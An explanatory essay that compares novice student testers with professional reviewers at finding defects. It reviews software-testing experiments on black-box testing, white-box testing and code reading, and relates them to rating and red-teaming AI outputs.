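# Can novice student testers stand in for expert reviewers when people search AI outputs for flaws?

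## Student testers, expert reviewers and the search for flaws in AI outputs

A team that is about to release an AI model has to check its outputs for flaws such as false statements, broken code and advice that could hurt someone. People do much of this checking. For a model that answers questions about medicines, for example, the team could hire three pharmacists for a week or a hundred students for an afternoon on roughly the same budget. The right choice depends on how well people without expertise find flaws, and on which flaws they find.

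Software engineering researchers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. Professional programmers are hard to recruit and expect a competitive fee, while students are easy to reach, so the great majority of controlled experiments in the field use students. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, reviewed the long argument over whether that is acceptable. These experiments have also produced measurements of how many mistakes students find in small programs. AI developers have since begun to ask students, the general public and crowd workers (people who take small paid tasks through an online platform) to look for flaws in models. It is unclear whether the older measurements predict anything about the newer work, and the two literatures use different terms.

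### A small program with one defect

Ammann and Offutt, in *Introduction to Software Testing*, use a short Java method that should count the zeros in an array, which is a numbered list of values. Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, teaches the basic terms with the same method. Written out in plain words instead of Java, it runs like this:

```
zeros found so far: 0
for each position in the array, from position 1 to the last:
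    if the entry at that position equals 0:
        add 1 to the zeros found so far
answer with the zeros found so far
```

The specification, or written description of what the program should do, requires the method to return the number of zeros in the array, or to stop with a particular kind of error message if there is no array (null in Java). Java numbers array entries from 0, but the loop starts at 1, so the method skips the first entry.

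That wrong starting value is a *defect* (many textbooks say "fault"), which is a mistake in the code. A *failure* is incorrect behaviour that is visible from outside the program. A program with a defect can run any number of times without a failure. For example, the method correctly returns 1 for the array [4, 6, 0], but for [0, 4, 6] it returns 0, when the correct answer is again 1.

Praphamontripong lists four conditions for catching a failure. The test has to reach the defective code, running that code has to put the program into a wrong internal state, that state has to carry through to the output, and the tester has to look at the wrong part of the output. The array [4, 6, 0] meets only the first two, because the loop counter starts at the wrong value but the entry it skips is not a zero. Only the last condition concerns the tester rather than the program.

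In *black-box testing*, testers work from the specification without seeing the code. A common method is equivalence partitioning, which Juristo, Vegas and colleagues describe in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*. The tester sorts the possible inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, then writes tests until every class has at least one. For the zero counter, the classes might be "no array", "an array without zeros" and "an array with zeros". Both [4, 6, 0] and [0, 4, 6] fall into the last class, but only the second exposes the defect, so a tester who picks one array from that class may miss it. A tester who also routinely tries the extremes of each class would eventually put a zero in the first position and expose the defect.

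In *white-box testing*, the tester reads the code and picks inputs that run a set share of its statements or branches. A branch is one of the possible outcomes of a decision in the code. In the example, the single test [4, 6, 0] reaches 100% branch coverage without revealing anything wrong. The loop both continues and ends, and the comparison with zero is false for the 6 and true for the 0.

In *code reading*, the reader does not run the program. In the version that Juristo and colleagues describe, the reader writes down what each of the smallest groups of lines does, combines these summaries into larger ones, and compares the result with the specification. For the zero counter, the innermost summary is "add one if this entry is zero" and the next is "count the zeros from the second entry onwards". The specification does not include "from the second entry onwards", so the reader finds the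 defect directly, without first seeing a failure.

### Where the right answer comes from

A tester who runs [0, 4, 6] sees a 0, which looks normal, and can recognise the failure only by knowing that the answer should have been 1. The source of that knowledge is called the *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and formally as a partial function from test activities to true or false. The function is partial because the oracle has no verdict for some tests. The paper also allows for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false.

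Barr and colleagues point out that when no automatic oracle can decide whether a result is correct, a person has to check it by hand, using informal expectations and knowledge of the subject. AI teams hire students or experts to do more or less this job. These reviewers have a weaker basis for judgment than testers in a classroom experiment with a written specification. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which covers AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, gives the reasons: the same request can produce different answers on different runs, more than one answer can be acceptable, and acceptability can depend on who is asking. A language model can also do the judging or write checks for others to run, but *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) warns that a check based on the model's guess can look exactly like one based on a written specification.

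### Revealing and noticing

Gómez, Aguilar and Ucán (2015), in *Efectividad de técnicas de prueba de software aplicadas por sujetos novicios*, who gave first-year students small programs with six seeded defects each (defects that the experimenters had put there), measured the students' work in two ways. An *observable defect* is one whose effect shows in the output of the tests a person ran, whether or not the person saw it. An *observed defect* is one that the person noticed and reported. The two counts give two rates. The *reveal rate* is observable defects divided by all defects, and the *notice rate* is observed defects divided by observable ones. Multiplied together they give the share of all defects that the tester reports:

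$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{all}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\text{observable}}{\text{all}}}_{\text{reveal rate}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{observable}}}_{\text{notice rate}}$$

Gómez and colleagues illustrate the difference between observable and observed defects with a tester whose tests expose three of six defects but who reports only one. Half the defects were observable (3/6 = 50%), and the tester noticed a third of those (1/3 = 33%), or 17% of all the defects (1/6).

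Suppose a second tester's tests expose only one defect, which the tester reports. This tester also scores 17%, but with a reveal rate of 17% and a notice rate of 100%. The two testers need different help despite having the same score. The first should compare outputs with the specification more carefully, which might double or triple the score without any new tests. More care would not raise the second tester's score, because testers can't notice defects that their tests don't reveal.

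The formula assumes that every report rests on a failed test. A white-box tester who spots the wrong starting value while reading the code, and never runs an array that begins with a zero, has observed a defect that the formula does not count as observable. For pure code reading, the split does not apply, and only the overall share can be used. If everyone in a group faces the same number of defects, dividing the average observed share by the average observable share gives the notice rate for the group's revealed defects taken together. People who revealed many defects count for more in this rate, and people who revealed none do not count.

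The formula also has no term for *false alarms*, which are reports of flaws that don't exist. Someone who declares every output wrong has a perfect notice rate. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of testing courses, describes false alarms and misses as the two classic errors in judging a test. For example, a tester might run the zero counter without an array, see it stop with an error message, and report a crash, even though the specification requires that behavior. Someone whose time usually costs more than the tester's then has to read the report, look up the specification and close the case.

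### Raters and red-teamers

In AI work, different people often handle the two steps of revealing a flaw and recognising it. A *rater* scores outputs that someone else has already produced, or marks what is wrong with them. Whoever chose the prompts has already set the reveal rate, so the rater only has to notice the flaws. *Red-teaming* means trying to make the system fail. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its 2024 guidance on generative AI as a structured exercise that probes a system for flaws such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs. A red-teamer writes the inputs and so has to do both steps.

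NIST (2025) ran a pilot evaluation that separated provoking flaws from judging them. Red-teamers tried to make three chatbot applications break their rules, for instance by getting a television guide to give away the ending of a series. Separate annotators then judged from the conversations whether the application had broken its rules. A questionnaire also asked the red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether it was obvious when one had worked. Because the conversations stay on file, annotators can still catch a flaw that a red-teamer provoked but overlooked. Such a flaw is usually lost when a student tester misreads an output and moves on.

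In the classroom, experimenters who seed six defects can calculate a student's reveal rate because they know the total. Nobody knows how many flaws a language model has, so nobody can calculate a strict reveal rate for a red-teamer. The usual substitute is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that somebody judged to have produced a failure. A higher attack success rate does not necessarily mean that a red-teamer found more flaws. Someone who finds one trick and uses it successfully ten times has a rate of 100% and has found one flaw, while someone who tries ten different ideas, three of which work, has a rate of 30% and may have found three.

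### What it would mean to stand in for an expert

The claim that students can stand in for experts has at least three meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest requirement for students to stand in for experts is that they give the same answer as professionals about which technique is better. This is enough for most software engineering researchers because, as Feitelson notes, their experiments usually compare one tool or method with another. Students could find a third as many defects as professionals and still be suitable, provided they do better with the same technique. But if they find next to nothing with either technique, the two will look equal even if one is better. The same requirement is enough for an AI team that only wants to know which of two versions of a model has fewer flaws.

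A much stronger claim is that a student finds as many flaws as an expert. Whether this is true matters to a team that wants to fix its model before release, because the team can't learn what to fix from a correct ranking of two versions.

The claim that students find as much for the same money can be true even if each student finds far less. Suppose an expert reports three of six defects for $200, or about $67 a defect, and a student reports one for $20. Ten students would also cost $200, which works out to about $33 a defect if together they find all six, but $200 if they all report the same one. Now suppose each student also files two false alarms, and an expert has to check all thirty reports at $10 each. The total rises to $500, or about $83 a defect even if the students find all six, so the lone expert is cheaper per defect, assuming nobody needs to check the expert's reports. Small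 changes in overlap or in the number of false alarms can change which option is cheaper, so a low hourly rate is weak evidence on its own that students are better value.

### Kinds of expertise, and the two kinds of red team

"Student" and "expert" are also rough labels. Feitelson's main complaint about the debate is that student status is only a proxy for proficiency, which comes from talent, training and work experience in varying proportions, and that experience counts only in the areas where a person has worked. At least three skills matter for finding flaws in AI outputs: testing technique, knowledge of the subject, and experience with AI systems. People can have any one of them without the others. A pharmacist may recognize a wrong dose at once but not know how to search for wrong doses systematically. A third-year computing student who partitions inputs well and uses chatbots every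 day may read the same dose without noticing the error.

Technique and AI experience seem likely to help mostly with revealing flaws, and subject knowledge mostly with noticing them. But how much subject knowledge a tester needs to notice a flaw varies widely. NIST's instructions to its red-teamers include a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu as an example of a faulty travel tip. Anyone who knows that Hawaii is a group of islands can catch that. Catching a plausible but non-existent bus connection to Baltimore harbour takes a local or someone willing to look it up.

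*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) divides the work along similar lines, with technical teams looking for weaknesses in the model itself, specialists in the field of use judging what would happen in practice, and policy experts spotting conflicts with regulation. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of red-teaming prompts. They argue that subject experts should also help make the earlier decision about what counts as harm.

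The standard distinction between expert and public red-teaming does not separate these skills. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) define expert red-teaming as work by professionals skilled in either attacking systems or the subject matter. So a security researcher with no medical training and a doctor who has never tried to trick a chatbot both qualify, though there is little reason to think they would find the same flaws. In public red-teaming, members of the general public try to make the system fail under organised conditions, and they need no background in attacking systems.

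Schwartz and colleagues see the public as a complement to experts rather than a cheaper version of them, because ordinary users put systems to uses that specialists don't anticipate, in languages and cultural settings that specialists may not know. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which describes a public exercise, lists related complaints about red-teaming inside companies: the teams are too alike, they are not sufficiently blinded, and they favour the developer's categories of harm over the ones users would name. If that is right, a public red team could be worth having even if it finds fewer flaws per person and per dollar than experts do, as long as it finds different ones.

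NIST's guidance adds that public exercises can work better with large groups, and it allows for experts to correct or verify prompts that members of the public have written. The novices then do much of the work of exposing flaws, while the experts spend their time on judgement.

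## How many defects first-year students find with black-box and white-box testing

In March 2013, Gómez and colleagues ran their testing experiment with 31 students at the Autonomous University of Yucatán in Mexico. The students were in the second semester of a software engineering degree and had taken one earlier programming course. Each student tested a program with six seeded defects. Together they filed eight correct reports out of a possible 186.

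In the weeks before the experiment, the students had lessons on both techniques and tried each one on a practice program that contained defects. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to one technique and one of two C programs, each about 250 lines long. One program, cmdline, reads a command line and prints a summary of its contents. The other, ntree, handles a tree-shaped data structure.

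The black-box students started with the specification and no code. They sorted the possible inputs into valid and invalid classes and wrote test cases from those classes before they could run the program. They then wrote down the outputs, compared them with the specification, and recorded any disagreements as defects.

The white-box students started with the code on paper and no specification. They wrote test cases meant to cover every branch, ran them, and wrote down the outputs. They then received the specification and looked for outputs that disagreed with it. Both groups therefore judged outputs against the same specification, but the white-box students had to choose their inputs without a description of what the program was for.

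### Eight reports out of 34 exposed defects

Gómez and colleagues give averages instead of counts, but the counts can be calculated from them. The highest score in either group was 16.67%, or one defect out of six, so every student reported either one defect or none. The 16 black-box students averaged 4.17%, so four of them must have reported one (4 × 16.67% ÷ 16 = 4.17%). The 15 white-box students averaged 4.45%, which also works out to four students. The other 23 students reported none. By the same arithmetic, the percentages of observable defects correspond to totals of 20 for the black-box group and 14 for the white-box group.

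| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 15 |
| Seeded defects, six per student | 96 | 90 |
| Observable (exposed by the student's tests) | 20 (20.83%) | 14 (15.56%) |
| Observed (reported by the student) | 4 (4.17%) | 4 (4.45%) |
| Notice rate | 20% | 29% |

Neither difference between the techniques was statistically significant (p = 0.92 for observed defects and 0.38 for observable ones).

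The students' tests left 152 of the 186 defects unexposed, so the students could have reported only 18% of the defects even if they had noticed every failure. They also missed about three quarters of the defects their tests did expose, although they had the specification. This second loss is the relevant one for a team that wants novices as raters, because it occurred when the students were judging outputs.

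The notice rates in the table are too rough to conclude that white-box testers are better at noticing. Each rate is a ratio of two group averages and is based on four reports, so one more report would have raised the black-box rate from 20% to 25% and the white-box rate from 29% to 36%. The white-box rate is also too high if any of its four reports came from reading the code instead of from a failed test.

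Some outside evidence suggests that testers often overlook failures. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, summarise a 1976 experiment by Hetzel with 39 participants, a mix of graduate students and professionals. The participants averaged more than three years of programming experience, but they noticed only about half of the failures that their tests revealed. The Yucatán first-years noticed failures at roughly half that rate.

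The program may have mattered more than the technique in whether students reported the defects their tests exposed. Tests exposed almost the same share of defects in both programs, 18 of 96 in cmdline and 16 of 90 in ntree. Students then reported six of the 18 in cmdline but only two of the 16 in ntree. With so few reports, this could be chance, and the difference in observed defects between programs was not significant. But a wrong summary of a command line may be easier to recognise than a wrong result from a tree, which would explain the difference.

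### Why "no difference" says little here

Equal averages mean little when nearly everyone scores zero. Statisticians call this a *floor effect*, in which scores bunch at the bottom of the scale and can hide a real difference.

In Yucatán, every score for observed defects was 0% or 16.67%, and such data can reveal only a large difference between the techniques. Four of the 15 white-box students observed a defect. For the gap to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, 11 of the 16 black-box students would have had to observe one. Even if black-box testing had doubled a student's chance of finding a defect, the experiment would probably have missed the effect. The scores also failed the normality check for the statistical model that Gómez and colleagues used, which they attribute to most students observing no defects.

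The counts of observable defects cover a wider range, with individual students exposing anywhere from none to half of the defects. Black-box testing led by about five percentage points, but a rough 95% interval, calculated from the published variances, runs from white-box about 7 points ahead to black-box about 17 points ahead.

Lott and Rombach recommend reading "no significant difference" to mean that any difference was too small for the analysis to detect. (Their worked example wrongly treats a statistical power of 90% as a detectable difference of 10%. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, but their advice is still sound.) On that reading, the Yucatán experiment shows how badly these students did with both techniques, but not which technique is better. So the students don't meet even the weakest standard for standing in for experts, which is to rank two techniques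 correctly.

### Experiments in which students found about half

Older students have done far better. Gómez and colleagues set their results beside four earlier experiments, in which the participants were in their third and fourth years:

| Experiment | Observed, black-box | Observed, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1994 | 51% | 52% |
| Germany, 1995 | 62% | 56% |
| United Kingdom, 1997 | 55% | 57% |
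| Spain, 2003 | 62% | 58% |
| Yucatán, 2013 (first-years) | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Erik Kamsties and Christopher Lott of the University of Kaiserslautern ran the two German experiments, extending a design that Basili and Selby (1985) had used with both students and professionals in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*. The first run had 27 students and the second had 23. After several lectures, the students spent a training week applying black-box testing, white-box testing and code reading to three short programs, one technique per program. They then had three sessions of three to four hours each within a week, in which every student used all three techniques, each on a different C program of 260 to 282 lines. During white-box testing, students could see how much of the code their tests had covered and add more until they reached full coverage or gave up. With every technique,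 students had to locate the mistakes in the code after recording failures.

Kamsties and Lott found no significant difference between the techniques in the share of failures observed, but black-box testing was the fastest. Lott and Rombach put the average at about 50% of known defects, slightly below the second-run figures in the table, perhaps because their average includes code reading. Roper, Wood and Miller (1997), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, repeated the comparison with 47 students and again found the techniques broadly similar, though which one did better depended on the program and its defects.

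These null results are more informative than the one from Yucatán, because the students found enough defects for a large difference to show. A pooled analysis is more informative still. In *Efficiency of Software Testing Techniques*, Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo (2017) combined eight experiments from five countries in a network meta-analysis, a method for comparing three or more treatments at once. They measured defects found per hour rather than the share of defects found. The Yucatán experiment is not among the eight.

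Black-box testing outperformed white-box testing by 0.24 standard deviations (95% interval −0.22 to 0.70). By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a fairly substantial advantage for black-box testing. The 2017 paper concludes that the techniques have similar detection rates, but a safer summary is that there is no clear winner. Results varied much more with the testers and the programs they tested. Black-box testers averaged 4.67 defects an hour in the first German run and 0.54 in the newest experiment in the pool, which the 2017 team ran in Ecuador.

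### Is it really the year of study?

Two or three more years at university is a weak explanation for the gap in the table, from about 4% to well over 50%. Gómez and colleagues lean towards that explanation and recommend that researchers use more experienced undergraduates. The recommendation is sensible for running experiments, since almost anything would be better than another floor effect.

Researchers can't randomly assign students to their first or fourth year. Fourth-years have had more teaching, but they are also the students who didn't drop out. The experiments in the table also differ in much more than the students' age. The German programs had up to 14 defects each, compared with six in Yucatán, and the defects were different and possibly easier to find. The German students each tested or read three programs instead of one, and they competed for small prizes. The first and last experiments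 took place nearly two decades apart and on different continents.

Juristo and colleagues provide a better comparison, because the Yucatán team adapted their materials, including versions of cmdline and ntree. Juristo's team ran the same experiment eight times with a total of 455 students at four universities in Spain and Uruguay, using programs with seven seeded defects. For the two testing techniques, they counted a success whenever a student wrote a test that would expose a given defect, whether or not the student noticed the failure. On average, black-box students succeeded 79% of the time and white-box students 78%. The corresponding Yucatán figures are the reveal rates of 21% and 16%, not the 4%.

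(The same choice of measure makes code reading look worse than it probably is. Its 47% in these experiments is the share of defects that readers actually reported, while the testers got credit for failures they might have overlooked. If testers noticed only 60% of what they exposed, the three techniques would come out level.)

At Universidad ORT in Uruguay, one of the four sites, the participants were second-year students with hardly any programming experience, fairly similar to the Yucatán first-years. They did worse than the Madrid students at white-box testing, which requires reading code, but stayed within Madrid's normal range at black-box testing. They had received three four-hour training sessions, and the exercise counted towards their grade. At two Spanish universities, where students were further along in their degrees but got only a refresher tutorial and had little of their grade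 depending on the exercise, black-box results fell below that range. Juristo and colleagues treat training and motivation only as possible explanations, since the sites differed in other ways too. But their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that inexperience alone keeps reveal rates around 20%.

The Ecuador experiment, which Gómez and colleagues ran in December 2014 with students in the last semester of a software engineering degree, shows the problem more clearly. The students had volunteered for a free ten-session workshop and practised on two programs. They then tested four Java programs with six defects each, the same number as in Yucatán. If advanced students reliably find half of the defects, these students should have done so.

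First-year students reported 18 of 108 defects (17%) with black-box testing and 20 of 108 (19%) with white-box testing. These figures come from the raw data, which the 2017 paper prints in full and which cover 36 attempts at testing, half with each technique. In 14 of the 36 attempts, the student found no defects. Lack of time does not obviously explain the low counts, since the student in the slowest attempt found no defects in 285 minutes, while the student in the fastest found four in 54 minutes.

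That is still about four times the rate of the Yucatán first-years, but part of the lead comes from the choice of programs. The Ecuadorian students did best on a banking program that no first-year had seen, reporting 19 of 60 defects (32%). On cmdline they reported 3 of 48 (6.25%), the same rate as the first-years (6 of 96). On ntree they reported 7 of 54, against the first-years' 2 of 90. Across these two programs, the final-year students found 10% of defects and the first-years 4%. This comparison is also imperfect, because the team had rewritten both programs in Java and seeded new defects. It does suggest that year of study has some effect, but explains only a small part of the gap between the first-years' 4% and the European results.

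The difference between banking and cmdline arose even though the team had put the same six types of defect into every program. Gómez and colleagues suspect that the students understood bank accounts better than command lines. If so, subject knowledge made a difference even in a classroom where everyone had a written specification. The experiment did not test that explanation directly, and two defects of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty.

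The researchers in Ecuador explicitly ignored false alarms, so none of these scores include a penalty for them. This may not matter much for comparing techniques, but an employer would want to know how many false reports came with the 38 good ones.

### Following the technique, and what that buys

Experiments like these compare instructions to apply a technique rather than the techniques themselves, since a student in the white-box group tries to run every branch but may not succeed. Vallespir, Bogado and Moreno, in *Do Novice Testers Satisfy Technique Prescription?*, checked how often novices manage it. Their 21 participants were fourth- and fifth-year computing students in Uruguay, so they were novices only at testing. The program had just 20 to 23 lines of Java code, which sort a list of numbers and remove the duplicates. The students had nine hours of training on the techniques and most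 of a working day for the task, but no tool to measure coverage.

Ten of the students had to run every statement at least once. Nine did, and the tenth missed one statement. The other eleven used a stricter criterion called *all-uses*. It pairs each place where the program stores a value in a variable with each place where the program could later read that value, and the tester must run every pair with no new value stored in between. Even this small program had between 113 and 124 pairs. The students covered between 56% and 98% of them, with a median of 83%.

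When students get poor results with a demanding technique, it is often unclear whether the technique or their use of it was the problem. Branch testing, the white-box technique in Yucatán, is stricter than running every statement and usually much easier than all-uses, but a 250-line program is more than ten times as long as the one in Vallespir's experiment. Gómez and colleagues report no coverage figures, so the white-box students may have exposed few defects because they missed many branches, or because running a branch often isn't enough to trigger the defect in it.

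*How do students test software units?* (Bijlsma, Doorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Edwards that gives good reason to take the second possibility seriously. Students in a data structures course wrote tests and were graded on how many branches the tests covered, which averaged 95.4%. When Edwards ran the tests against all the programs the students had submitted, they detected 13.6% of the bugs, slightly below the white-box reveal rate in Yucatán. Almost all of the students had tested only the default case, a habit known as happy path testing.

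Bijlsma and colleagues looked for the same habit in 31 first-year students in the Netherlands who had learned to program but had never been taught testing. The students proposed test cases for four short functions. In 33 cases, a student's whole set of tests contained only ordinary, expected inputs. The researchers found only nine test cases that looked like attempts to probe a boundary. One function was meant to return the length of the longest run of days below freezing, but its counter started at −1 instead of 0. The counter went back to 0 on the first day without frost, so a run that began on day one came out a day short.

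One student proposed "at least one temperature below zero" as the only test. The temperatures 3, −1, 2 fit that description, and the function correctly returns 1 for them. It also returns 1 for −1, −1, 0, 1, which is wrong because the frost lasted two days. To think of that input, a tester has to consider frost on the first day. Few of the students tested this way, although most believed they tested systematically.

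## How students compare with professionals in software engineering studies

Most experiments with student testers include no professionals, so they can't show how much better a professional would have done. But between 1982 and 1984, Basili and Selby had 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers use the same three techniques on small programs.

The students came from an upper-level software design course at the University of Maryland, 29 of them in autumn 1982 and 13 in autumn 1983. They were much more experienced than the first-years in Yucatán. Some were graduate students, some had part-time jobs, and on average they had about a year and a half of professional experience. The professionals, who took part in autumn 1984, wrote ground support software for satellites at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. They averaged ten years of experience and had mostly used black-box testing.

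The four programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a database of bibliographic references, each 145 to 365 lines long. Together they had 34 defects, many of them accidental mistakes by the original programmers. Each person worked on three of the programs, using code reading on one, black-box testing on another and white-box testing on the third. The white-box testers wrote tests to run every statement, then handed back the code and checked the outputs against the specification.

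The groups found the following average numbers of defects per program:

| | Students, 1982 | Students, 1983 | Professionals, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 13 | 32 |
| Code reading | 4.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Black-box testing | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| White-box testing | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The professionals did best with code reading, second best with black-box testing and worst with white-box testing, and the differences were statistically significant. The 1982 students also did worst with white-box testing, but they did equally well with code reading and black-box testing. The 1983 students showed no significant difference between the techniques, though with 13 people the study could have detected only a large one.

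Suppose a software company had used the student results to choose a technique for its own programmers. Based on the 1982 results, it would have avoided white-box testing, and that was right for the professionals too. But those results gave it no reason to prefer code reading, and it might well have picked black-box testing, which had the highest average in both student groups. On the 1984 figures, its programmers would then have found fewer defects than they could have. From the 1983 results alone, the company would have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

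So even the weakest claim for students, that they rank techniques as professionals do, can fail, though the evidence for a failure here is not very strong. Basili and Selby analysed the three groups separately and did not test whether the rankings differed by more than chance. A difference between techniques can be significant in one group and not in another by chance alone. The groups also tested different selections of programs, and the professionals' versions were written in Fortran while the students' were in Simpl-T.

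### Most of the professionals' lead was in code reading

The professionals found almost exactly as many defects as the 1982 students with black-box and white-box testing. They found more defects overall only because they found more by code reading.

Ten years of experience gave a similarly modest advantage when the groups tested the same program. On the text formatter, the professionals averaged 4.2 defects, the 1982 students 4.1 and the 1983 students 3.2. On the list operations, the professionals averaged 5.2 and the 1982 students 4.3. Nearly everyone did poorly on the database program, which had 12 defects; the professionals averaged 3.4 and the 1983 students 3.3.

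The professionals were faster, though, finding 2.3 defects an hour, against 1.6 for the 1982 students and 1.0 for the 1983 students. An employer who pays by the hour would care about speed at least as much as the totals.

A later experiment found a much wider gap in code reading. McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues (2009), in *The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques*, gave about 200 lines of Java with 14 seeded defects to 36 third- and fourth-year students and 26 professionals, most of whom had worked in industry for more than four years. Participants could not run the code, and each followed one of three reading methods. One used a checklist of common mistakes, and the other two involved tracing typical uses of the program through the code. The method made no significant difference in either group.

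Experience did make a difference. Averaged over the three methods, the students found 2.9 defects and the professionals 5.0.

McMeekin and colleagues also counted false alarms, which many of these experiments leave out. Students filed an average of 1.3 each and professionals 0.5. For every ten correct reports, students filed about four false alarms and professionals filed one. One professional filed eight of that group's 13 or so false alarms, and without that person the professionals' rate would have been even lower.

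Some of this gap may come from training, since the students had attended at most one lecture on code inspection. The best student found ten defects, as many as the best professional, but spent 24 minutes longer than any other student using the same method.

It makes some sense that professionals would be furthest ahead in reading, since programmers read other people's code all the time but few regularly sort inputs into equivalence classes. The reading results are probably more relevant to a team that needs people to review AI-generated code, because a reviewer often has only the code and a description of what it should do.

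### Students noticed as much as professionals did

For the 1982 students and the professionals, Basili and Selby also give reveal and notice rates for the two testing techniques:

| | Students, 1982 | Professionals, 1984 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal rate | 75% | 62% | 68% |
| Notice rate | 71% | 70% | 70% |

The students' higher reveal rate is mostly due to which programs each group tested. Both groups exposed between five and six defects per program, but the professionals had more defects to expose because their set included the database program.

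People with ten years of experience overlooked as large a share of the failures on their own screens as people with less than two. The first-years in Yucatán, by contrast, noticed only about a quarter of the failures they exposed. If the two experiments are comparable, people get much better at noticing failures somewhere between the first and last years of university, and then stop improving. That is a big assumption, since the experiments took place three decades apart with different programs and defects. But there is no sign here that replacing advanced students with professionals would help a team notice a larger share of the failures it exposes, at least when everyone has a written specification.

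White-box testing did worse than black-box testing in both groups, but for different reasons. The 1982 students' white-box tests exposed 1.4 fewer defects per program than their black-box tests, and the students noticed similar shares of the exposed defects with both techniques. The professionals exposed about as many defects with either technique but noticed a smaller share of them with white-box testing. Student results can therefore rank the techniques correctly and still mislead about why one is worse. Someone using the student data to improve white-box testing would work on how people choose inputs, while the professional data would lead them to work on how people check outputs.

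Some of the missed failures were obvious. When a word didn't fit on a line, the text formatter printed an error message containing the phrase "word to long". In 73% of the test sessions with that program, the misspelling appeared in the tester's output and the tester didn't report it. Some testers may have noticed it and decided it wasn't worth reporting.

### Defects that nobody planted

A score based on seeded defects measures how well people find flaws the experimenters thought of. Finding flaws that nobody knew about may be the more relevant skill for someone searching an AI system.

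There is a little evidence that experience matters more for finding unseeded defects than for finding seeded ones, which researchers plant deliberately. In one experiment, second-year students spent two hours searching event-driven Java programs, which respond to events such as mouse clicks. They found none of the unseeded defects, whether they used black-box testing or code reading. In a repeat with third- and fourth-year students, the black-box testers found many of these defects, but the code readers still found none. Neither experiment showed a significant difference between the two techniques on the seeded defects.

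The repeat differed from the original in other ways, including more than twice as many seeded defects, so the extra year or two of study may not be the whole explanation. If the extra study is even part of the explanation, experiments with seeded defects understate what a team loses by using beginners. Such experiments would also hide an advantage of black-box testing, because a tester who tries unusual inputs can find by chance a failure that no one predicted.

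The scoring method also affects the comparison. If researchers mark reports against a list of seeded defects, they may count a real but unlisted defect as a false alarm, or ignore it. In the study by McMeekin and colleagues, over 60% of the professionals remarked that the code and diagrams had no documentation, and they regarded this as an important defect. Only 17% of the students mentioned it, and none of them called it a defect. The professionals got no credit for reporting the missing documentation because it was not one of the 14 seeded defects.

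### The dispute over student subjects

Researchers have long argued over using students as subjects, and journals sometimes reject papers for it. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2018), in *The Price of Using Students*, counted the participants in experiments that three journals published between 2015 and 2017. Only 139 of the 1,752 participants (8%) were professionals.

In *Empirical Software Engineering Experts on the Use of Students and Professionals*, Falessi, Juristo and colleagues defend the use of students in experiments. They developed 14 statements from a discussion among 65 researchers at a 2014 meeting. Like Feitelson, they object to the labels, since many final-year students already have jobs and students don't change overnight when they are hired. They also point out that professionals are rarely a random sample, because a manager may send whoever is least busy or the keenest may volunteer.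 Most of the other attendees they surveyed disagreed with the statements about the drawbacks of professionals.

The best evidence for using students comes from two experiments by Porter, Votta and others on finding faults in software requirements. In both experiments, readers did better when they followed scenarios, which direct them towards particular kinds of fault, than when they used a checklist or no set method. With scenarios, the detection rate rose from 35% to 51% for students and from 21% to 38% for professionals. These gains of 16 and 17 percentage points are almost identical, so a company relying on the student results would have been right to choose scenarios. But it would have overestimated the share of faults its own staff would find, because the students had higher detection rates both with and without scenarios.

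The other comparisons that Falessi and colleagues cite are less decisive. Salman and colleagues found that students and professionals wrote code of similar quality when both groups were using a new approach for the first time. Runeson found that first-year students took significantly longer over their tasks than graduate students, but the data were not good enough to show whether the graduate students resembled professionals. Höst and colleagues found only minor differences between final-year students and professionals in judging which factors affect how long a project takes. Sjøberg and Bergersen object that this study compared opinions, for which skill matters less than it does for performance.

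Sjøberg and Bergersen mainly argue that which of two methods works better can depend on the skill of the person using it. They call this a reversal effect. For example, working in pairs helped junior developers but made senior ones worse. Certain standard design patterns mostly hindered students and mostly helped the most experienced professionals. In such cases, adding more students to an experiment would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

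Those examples don't involve searching for defects, but two others do. Feitelson describes five runs of an experiment on a reading technique that requires people to express requirements in a formal notation. The three runs with undergraduates showed no benefit, but the two with graduate students and practitioners did show one. This is probably because the notation was too hard for the undergraduates.

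The other example comes from the paper by Falessi and colleagues, though it counts against their argument. Ciolkowski pooled 21 runs of experiments on perspective-based reading, in which each reader checks a document from the point of view of someone who will use it, such as a tester. The technique worked better than the alternatives for professionals but had no consistent effect for students. One explanation is that the professionals did those jobs, while the students had to imagine them.

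These results conflict less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Students seem to be a reasonable guide when a short lesson is enough for them to follow both methods properly, as it was with scenarios, but they are a bad guide when one method relies on something they haven't learned yet. Feitelson largely agrees, and accepts students for basic programming tasks and for tools that are quick to learn.

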